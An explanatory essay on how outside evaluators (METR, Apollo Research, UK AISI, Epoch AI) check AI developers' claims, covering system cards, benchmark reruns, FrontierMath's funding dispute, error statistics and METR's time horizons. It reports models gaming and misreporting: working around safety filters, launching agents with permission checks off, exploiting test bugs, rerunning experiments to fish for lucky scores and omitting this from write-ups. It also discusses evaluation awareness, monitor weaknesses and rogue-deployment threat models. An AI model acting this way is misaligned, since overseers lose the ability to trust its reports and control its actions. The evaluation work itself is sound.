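# Independent evaluation of AI reasoning models: how METR, Apollo Research, UK AISI and Epoch AI check what developers claim

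## What developers claim and who checks it

In an independent evaluation, people outside an AI company check what the company reports about its models. Developers, the companies that train and release the models, first run their own tests and publish the results. An external evaluator then runs further tests or judges whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. Organisations that do this work include METR and Epoch AI, both nonprofits; Apollo Research, a company; and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government.

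Most of the newest models are reasoning models, language models that developers have trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. The text of those steps is the model's chain of thought, and users often cannot see it. A chain of thought can be short or very long, so a model's test score depends partly on test-time compute, the computation used to answer one question. More test-time compute can raise the score without any change to the model.

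On 1 September 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, along with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more than 200 pages long and describes one model under two names. Fable is for the general public and has safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has the same weights (the numbers that training produces) but looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. The opening summary contains four kinds of claim, which can be wrong in different ways: benchmark results, a judgement that the model falls below a danger threshold, a description of how it behaves, and a conclusion about overall risk.

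### Four kinds of claim

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Anthropic reports that the model set records on several third-party benchmarks and that the company ran most of its evaluations in-house. Readers can misinterpret a score, even though it looks like the most solid fact in the card.

The model a developer tests may not be the one customers get. The blogger paddo (2026) noted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scores 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards lowered its score on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic published both figures and explained the gap in a footnote. By paddo's account, it had been less forthcoming in July, when users complained that the previous version, Fable 5, had got dumber. An outside benchmarking group found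 the reason in a day. The weights were the same, but an automatic filter was passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Test questions also leak into training data. Epoch AI warns that a model may have been trained on a benchmark's questions or similar ones, which can inflate its score without improving its ability. One remedy is to use held-out problems, which the evaluator keeps from the developer so that no model can have trained on them.

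Test settings can change a model's score substantially. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributes the difference to settings but could not identify which ones, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt they used. Differences in the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, make scores even harder to compare. For example, a model that solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten would score 10% with one attempt at each problem, but about 65% with ten independent attempts if any success counts.

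Developers also choose which results to highlight. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the announcement of the next version on 9 November, opens with results from prerelease testing, including the solution of two open problems in black-hole physics and a formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These results are impressive, but a list of successes is a poor guide to how often the model succeeds, which someone with a different problem needs to know. In the September card's tables comparing rival models, Anthropic generally took other developers' figures from their own publications or from public leaderboards, so neighbouring columns may reflect different settings.

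A danger threshold is the level of capability at which a developer has said a risk becomes serious. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has reached its CB-1 threshold, meaning the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model has not reached CB-2, at which it would replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon.

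A developer that places a model below CB-2 is claiming that the model cannot do something, and tests are bad at showing that. Tests also leave a lot to judgement. On a test of online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored inside the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test no longer seemed hard enough to be informative and its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but the developer still decided how much the score meant. Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, so "below the threshold" may mean different things in two successive documents.

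An outside evaluator who tests a model before release may get an unfinished checkpoint, a version the developer saved during training, that differs from the model eventually released. METR's (2026) published observations on Mythos 5.2, for example, concern an early snapshot and date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model came out.

Claims about behaviour concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it has finished a task. It also reports that the model does slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. Through internal monitoring, Anthropic found the model working around safety filters and launching other agents with permission checks switched off. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.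 Anthropic found no sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and no long-running strategic deception in this monitoring. Such deception would be a form of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Evaluation awareness makes audits harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Anthropic looks for this awareness with tools that read a model's internal activity. In 35% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1, and 43% for Mythos 5.2, the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The objection seems right, since a clean audit could come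 from a well-behaved model or from one that behaves well only when it suspects an audit. Monitoring real use partly avoids this problem, but Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it has tested at controlling its own chain of thought and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

The conclusion about overall risk is the broadest claim in the card. Anthropic now assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) as "low rather than very low". This conclusion comes from a risk report, a developer's written argument that the risk from its models is at a stated level, rather than from a test. In the August report, Anthropic bases the argument about misalignment on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong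 covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Its support for the claim about unnoticed misalignment includes the results of its behaviour tests, so any effect of evaluation awareness on those tests also affects the conclusion. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. It attributes the change from "very low" to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to a benchmark result. Checking this kind of reasoning requires the company's internal evidence, so outsiders cannot do it by running the model.

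### Which way the errors run

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best. It includes writing better prompts, supplying tools, allowing more attempts and more test-time compute, and sometimes training the model further on the kind of task being tested. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, so a score is roughly a lower bound on what the model can do, unless the model cheated or the questions leaked. The score alone doesn't show how much better the model might do with more help.

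Developers want that floor to be high for capabilities that sell the product, and they will work to raise it. For dangerous capabilities, a high score can bring delay, expensive safeguards and bad publicity, so developers have reason to welcome a modest score from a modest effort. This can skew the results without anyone lying, if a team keeps tuning when a coding score is disappointing but stops when a bioweapons score is reassuring. Advertised capabilities are therefore likely to be overstated and dangerous ones understated, even within a single document.

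Some capabilities do not fit this tendency neatly. Skill at cybersecurity, for example, is both attractive to customers and hazardous. Anthropic describes the September model as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it has released, and it also offers business customers a product, running on Mythos 5.1, that scans their code for vulnerabilities. The two motives conflict in this case, and it is hard to guess from outside which is stronger.

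External evaluators can also fail to elicit a model's full ability. In an extreme case from Epoch AI, a model called Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs of GPQA Diamond, where blind guessing would earn 25%. The model had often failed to put its answers in the required format, and the scoring rule gives no points for a badly formatted answer, even a correct one. The 15% was therefore not a valid measure of its scientific knowledge. The below-chance score made this problem easy to spot. But when an agent fails a long programming task because the evaluator's scaffold lacked a suitable tool, the result looks much the same as a failure of ability.

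When an outsider scores below an advertised number, either the developer overstated the capability or the outsider elicited it badly, and telling which requires knowing the settings both sides used. If an outsider gets a model to do something dangerous that its developer had reported it could not do, that is close to conclusive evidence that the report was wrong. An outsider's low score on a dangerous capability is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, on 38 of its own hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper bound on the model's capability. It could not find one, and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

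When a model cheats on a test, its score can't be treated even as a lower bound on its ability. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model exploited bugs in the tests and used forbidden shortcuts more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR regards neither figure as a robust measurement.

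### Who does the checking

*Making sense of AI* traces Epoch AI back to 2021, when a group of volunteers collected data on machine-learning models. After the success of their 2022 paper on trends in training compute, they founded Epoch AI, which is now a research nonprofit that relies on donors and also takes commissions. Much of its work, such as tracking chips and data centres and forecasting economic effects, has little to do with checking claims. When it does check a developer's claims, it usually reruns a benchmark under consistent, documented settings. For most of the benchmarks it runs, it publishes the logs so that anyone can read the model's answers. It also builds its own benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI reports its own benchmark runs only for models it can access, which excludes models that developers use only internally.

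The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It was the first publicly backed institute of its kind, according to Thian in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced a new team on criminal misuse. The institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff, tests leading models before and after their release, and reports its findings to the British and allied governments. Its subjects include cyberattacks, the strength of safeguards, and the ability of AI systems to copy themselves or manipulate people. It typically checks for dangerous capabilities. For example, in the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported the institute's tests on cyber ranges,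 which are mock computer networks for practising attacks, alongside five cyber evaluations of its own. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which Epoch AI uses for its benchmark runs.

Apollo Research specializes in scheming and, according to its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024), was founded in mid-2023. The timeline in its *About Apollo* lists a test of OpenAI's o1 before the model's public release in 2024 and, in the same year, what Apollo calls the first evidence that frontier models can scheme. Apollo worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that serves as a project's legal home, until January 2026, when it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It now has investors and a separate product team that builds tools for monitoring AI agents.

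Apollo's usual check is to put a model in a situation where deception would help it reach a goal, then study what it does and what it writes in its chain of thought. The results can be hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reported Apollo's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The newer model may have noticed tests less often, or noticed them without saying so. In November 2026, Apollo announced a four-month pilot at OpenAI with six embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

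METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center. According to METR's *Updates*, it took its new name and became a standalone nonprofit in December 2023. METR tests leading AI agents to judge how likely it is that the companies building them will lose control of them, and it is funded mainly by donations. For most of its history, it has usually tested what agents can do on a computer, often giving the result as a time horizon. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations going back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. METR did most of these in partnership with the developer, though it tested models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families without any company's involvement.

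METR has said that it never meant to claim it had audited anything, after some people took it for the industry's auditor. It described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, and said nobody should consider either model audited because of it. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect the decision to release. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. It never had the final version of GPT-4, and it could not fine-tune the model, that is, train it further to see what else it could do.

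METR's role has grown a good deal since then. In October 2025 it reviewed a written risk argument from Anthropic rather than testing a model, and found the evidence clear in general and the reasoning mostly clear, with a few issues. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR concluded that the agents these companies use internally could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating by itself without any human knowing, and that the agents plausibly had a reason to do so (summarised in METR's *Progress Report*, 2026). METR has also spent three weeks attacking each of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents, and published the weaknesses it found.

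METR still does not present its model evaluations as audits. In June 2026 it asked readers not to take its work on GPT-5.6 Sol for "robust formal oversight or accountability". In September METR (2026) wrote that its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Readers of system cards could easily miss this. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites METR's external testing as consistent with its own view that the model poses a low risk in automated AI research. That agreement is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be, because METR (2026) based its assessment primarily on background about earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days of access.

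## Re-running benchmarks on held-out problems: Epoch AI

Re-running a benchmark takes much less cooperation from the developer than METR's reviews do. Once a model is on sale, an outsider can pay for access, run the same test and compare the results. In its best-known comparison of this kind, Epoch AI ran its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The released model scored less than half of what OpenAI had advertised.

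In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original problems written by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI kept nearly all of them unpublished. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a computer can check.

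### From 25% to 10%

OpenAI announced o3 in a livestream in December 2024, months before customers could buy access to it. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying in the livestream that every model then on offer scored below 2% on FrontierMath, and that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI also published a lower score for o3, which got far less attention.

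The same thing happened with a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported 32%, again alongside a much lower figure, and Epoch AI measured 11% at high reasoning effort. Epoch AI's staff did not know what explained the higher numbers, but suggested extreme compute, extra tools, a better scaffold or majority voting (running the model many times and submitting its most common answer). They were fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model.

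OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates Epoch AI's results to 18 April. The model scored about 10%, which matched the lower figure OpenAI had published in December rather than the one it had promoted.

Epoch AI said the gap might exist because OpenAI had used more test-time compute, a more powerful scaffold, or a different set of problems. It soon emerged that OpenAI had also released a different model from the one it tested, which was a fourth possible reason.

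Test-time compute is the best-supported explanation, since Chen mentioned it when announcing the score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a prerelease o3 on its own benchmark, said that every version OpenAI later released used less compute than the one the foundation had tested.

There is also good evidence that the model changed. BusinessGhana reports ARC Prize's statement that the public o3 "is a different model", tuned for chat and products. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the production version for speed and real-world use, and benchmark "disparities" might follow. It is less clear that the change affected the FrontierMath score much. The lower December figure was already close to 10%, and it presumably came from the December model. If so, most of the gap came from how OpenAI ran the model to get the higher figure.

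The scaffold explanation is plausible, but nobody produced direct evidence for it. Scaffolds can matter this much on other tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, switching scaffolds alone makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Scaffold and compute are also hard to separate, because a scaffold that makes many attempts and takes a vote also uses more compute.

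A harder set of problems could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. OpenAI may have used an early release of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180 and nothing else had changed, o3 would have got at least 45 out of 290, or 15.5%, even if it had failed all 110 added problems. The minimum could be slightly lower, because Epoch AI may have dropped some of the older problems or put them among the ten that, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it made public.

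### Could it have been luck?

A score on a limited number of problems is an estimate, and a different selection of equally hard problems would give a somewhat different result. For a score p on n problems, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Epoch AI's result was 10% on 290 problems, so the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points and the interval runs from 6.5% to 13.5%. The Wilson interval, which works better for scores near zero, runs from 7.1% to 14.0%. OpenAI's 25% is far above both intervals.

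OpenAI's figure also has sampling error. If it came from 180 problems, the 95% interval around 25% runs from about 19% to 31%. The two scores differ by 15 points, about four times the standard error of 3.7 points. A gap that large would arise by chance from the choice of problems less than once in 10,000 tries. This calculation treats the two sets of problems as separate random samples, but they probably overlapped, which makes chance even less likely to explain the gap.

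By the same arithmetic, small differences in scores are weak evidence that one model is better. On about 290 FrontierMath problems, o3-mini's lead over o3 of 11% to 10% is less than half a standard error, though BusinessGhana describes o3-mini as outperforming o3. The error bars in Epoch AI's main charts extend one standard error either way, so they would cover the true value only about two-thirds of the time. The 3-point margin on either side of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 55% on GPQA Diamond also appears to be one standard error. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide and would still exclude the 65% that Anthropic claimed.

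None of these intervals accounts for a developer trying several settings and reporting only the best score. This practice pushes the reported score up no matter how many problems the test contains.

### Who owned the problems

Until the o3 announcement, outsiders had good reason to believe that no developer could see FrontierMath's problems. Contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements and been told not to discuss the problems by email. Early versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI. Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support on 20 December 2024, the day of the announcement, and some contributors learned of the connection only after that.

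Criticism followed in January 2025, and Epoch AI set out its terms with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which formed the core of the benchmark. It owned them and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a held-out set. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the test privately as often as it liked, unlike its competitors.

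The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the sponsorship publicly. Epoch AI asked for permission before launching the benchmark in November and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. Its failure to inform the mathematicians is harder to excuse because, by its own account, the contract did not stop it from telling them that an AI company was paying. It told some of them that a developer was involved, without naming it, but many others did not know.

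Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called this a mistake and said the organisation should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that he said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Critics replied that outsiders could not check this. They added that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by running it on many experimental models and keeping the changes that raise the score. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3.

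Epoch AI's main safeguard was a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising that set in January 2025, so nobody had checked the 25% score against it when OpenAI announced the result. Epoch AI's lead mathematician personally believed the score but said that Epoch AI could not yet vouch for it. With only 50 problems, a model that scored 10% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 21%, so the set could reveal wholesale memorisation but easily miss a modest advantage.

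I see no sign in the scores that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers.

Such training would presumably have helped the released model too, but that model scored 10%. The damage was to trust in the benchmark, and requiring evaluators to disclose funding and data access alongside a score would have prevented most of it. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about both before they took part. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI now discloses on its results pages.

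### Corrected answers and harder problems

FrontierMath also had errors unrelated to OpenAI. Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a second version a month later. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Earlier scores, including o3's, came from the faulty version, and many were probably too low because a wrong answer key marks correct solutions as failures. But the errors are a poor explanation for the gap between 25% and 10%, since OpenAI's problems came from the same flawed benchmark.

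Epoch AI now publishes the conditions of a FrontierMath run. The model can reason at length and run Python code, and it submits its answer as a short Python program. It can use up to 1,000,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), but at 660,000 it must submit an answer in its next message. It earns one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. Epoch AI publishes logs only for the public problems, because logs for the private ones would reveal them. However, when it tests a model through a developer's servers, it has to send the private problems to those servers.

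An evaluator's own technical faults can also distort a score, usually by lowering it. When Epoch AI tested models served by outside hosting companies, it found cut-off answers, empty answers and, in one case, a reasoning-effort setting that never reached the model, so low, medium and high effort gave the same performance. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on a customer-service benchmark differed by 23 percentage points between two ways of connecting to the model. Prompts seem to matter less on simple tests. With different prompts and randomness settings, an OpenAI open-weight model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, a spread within the noise for a test that has only 198 questions.

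Models have since solved every problem in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, at least once. The tier has 43 research-level problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last remaining one in September 2026. This is a weaker result than one model solving all 43 in a single run. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models.

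One successor, described by Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős*, uses problems whose answers nobody knows, so there is no answer key for a developer to obtain. Bloom chose 68 open problems from a list of 652 associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Five AI systems each got $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none.

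A 3% success rate at $300 a problem is compatible with the open problems that AI companies announced they had solved in 2026, since a larger budget or a different choice of problems could produce better results. Adamczewski and Bloom do not dispute those solutions, but they point out, following the mathematician Terence Tao, that successes reported without the failed attempts are "a numerator without a denominator". The announcements often omit the cost and the amount of human guidance as well. The test also does not establish that GPT-6 Astra was better than the other four models, since two successes against none in 68 attempts could easily be luck.

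### Merging benchmarks into one index

Benchmarks saturate so quickly that it is hard to compare models released a few years apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to solve this by putting many benchmarks, currently 41, on a single scale. Two models can be compared even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks, provided that other models' results link the benchmarks they were tested on.

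The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. A third number, the slope α, describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 180 should score 95%. Above that, even a large gain in capability adds little to the score, so estimating capability requires harder tests. Epoch AI fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a model's rating can shift when new results for other models are added. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, also uses the ratings to look for sudden accelerations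 in AI progress.

Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at medium effort, 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and Epoch AI found that they do. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of models was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.68 for benchmarks from different subject areas, so a single score still leaves out a fair amount of variation.

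The index is also only partly independent of developers. Epoch AI says some scores for older benchmarks come from developers' own reports, so a company could raise its rating by publishing only its best results. The index is a useful summary of the evidence, but it is a weaker check on any one claim than running the benchmark again.

In 2026 Epoch AI's figures agreed with developers' in some cases but not others. Epoch AI reports that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond match independent runs, which is reassuring after the discrepancy over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores for coding agents are more contentious. In early September, Marie (2026) observed in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the published scores made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look like the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Marie distrusted that ranking because developers had revealed so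 little about their scaffolds, prompts and methods.

Epoch AI's software ratings rank two of those models in a different order. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Fable 5.1 a software score of 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164. Astra led the overall index by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 for mathematics. The two comparisons use different collections of tests, so they do not prove that any published score was false, but they do show how much a claim to have the best coding model depends on who picks the tests.

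A high rating is also weak evidence that a model can do a particular job. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The tasks and the standard both came from one organisation, so other employers might reach a different verdict.

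Epoch AI has also begun to check other people's tests. In October, Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* a project called Benchmark Reviews, which audits the quality of benchmarks. This seems sensible after the errors in FrontierMath.

### A research paper as the held-out problem

Leading developers say they are building automated AI researchers. To test how close they are, Epoch AI used InnovationEval, which uses a whole research project as the held-out problem. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They chose a recent paper by human researchers on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen the paper to invent a training method that worked as well as SDPO.

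Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. Neither had internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

Neither came close. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But Sol's method made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

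The models' own write-ups gave a much better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary slightly by chance, and had benefited from the lucky ones. On average, the best of ten equally good runs will score about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level. Transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also described their methods as more novel than they were. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a human had to check every result, which removes some of the benefit of automating the research.

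Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention where the idea came from, although it had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but abandoned it after several poor results. Neither model matched the original paper's results, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. That suggests these models still had difficulty implementing research ideas as well as coming up with them.

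The study covers only one research problem, and Owen and Bye call the results early. They also say recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. The study shows that a held-out paper is useful as a test only for a short time, since the next generation of models may have trained on it.

### Settings the public cannot buy

A re-run can show whether a score reproduces under stated conditions. Epoch AI's test of o3 did this for OpenAI's lower figure, though only approximately, because the model and the problems had both changed. It could not check the 25% score, because none of the versions OpenAI released in April 2025 used as much compute as the one ARC Prize had tested before release. The higher score may be entirely accurate, but it came from a way of running o3 that customers could not buy, so they could learn little from it about the product they would get.

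The expensive setting may matter more, however, for judging how far AI has advanced. It can indicate what cheaper models will do later, and a developer can use it internally long before then. Outsiders can examine such performance only with the developer's help. OpenAI has sometimes helped. For example, it gave Epoch AI raw chains of thought from o3-mini for FrontierMath problems, and Epoch AI had 14 mathematicians analyse 29 of them. To check the 25%, Epoch AI would have needed to run the December version of o3 itself, with the same compute and scaffold, on problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

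## Measuring the length of task a model can complete: METR

A FrontierMath score gives the share of problems a model solved. METR instead tries to measure how much work a model could take on, in human working time. If a model succeeds in half of its attempts at tasks that take skilled people two hours, its time horizon is two hours. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost METR's chart of these figures, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work.

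A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are for humans, not how long the agent can run unattended, as people often assume. When agents can complete a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. In a January note from METR (2026), one of the method's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour (work in which each step depends on the one before) that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

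### From test runs to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, using 66 new short tasks and two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and those in the original set take humans between one second and 16 hours. Each has a clear criterion for success that a computer can check.

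Each task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. Debugging a complicated system can be a single long task, because each repair may expose a fault that nobody could have found earlier.

METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. For tasks with no reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed while checking the task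 for faults.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests a model. METR first tries the model on a small development set, chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set. Software and human reviewers search the results for cheating, and METR checks whether the model had a large enough token budget.

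Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time humans need for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and the slope β describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Because of the logarithm, going from five minutes to ten counts as the same step in difficulty as going from five hours to ten.

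Suppose an agent succeeds in 77% of its runs on 30-minute tasks and 35% of its runs on four-hour tasks. The natural logarithm of the odds (successes divided by failures) is about 1.2 for the short tasks and −0.6 for the long ones. It falls by 1.8 over three doublings of task length, so β is 0.6. At a 50% success rate, the logarithm of the odds is zero. Falling from 1.2 to zero at 0.6 per doubling takes two doublings from 30 minutes, so the time horizon is two hours.

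A real fit uses every run on more than a hundred tasks, but the numbers in the example are realistic. The average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is about 0.6. With that slope, the agent in the example would succeed 23% of the time on eight-hour tasks and 14% of the time on 16-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which for this agent would be about 24 minutes. Someone deciding what to delegate without checking the result would probably care more about the 80% figure. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

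METR's formula is nearly the same as the one Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates how hard a benchmark is from how well models do on it, whereas METR uses the time humans need. This makes METR's result easier to interpret, but the result depends on human time being a good guide to how difficult a task is for AI models.

A model's time horizon is only a rough guide to which tasks it can complete. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, but the model did not have an even chance on every task of about that length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

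### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025 and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3. The 80% horizon was 25 minutes. METR also assessed whether GPT-5, or a somewhat better model like it, could cause a catastrophe by escaping human control. It concluded that this was unlikely through the automation of AI research or through "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside anyone's control.

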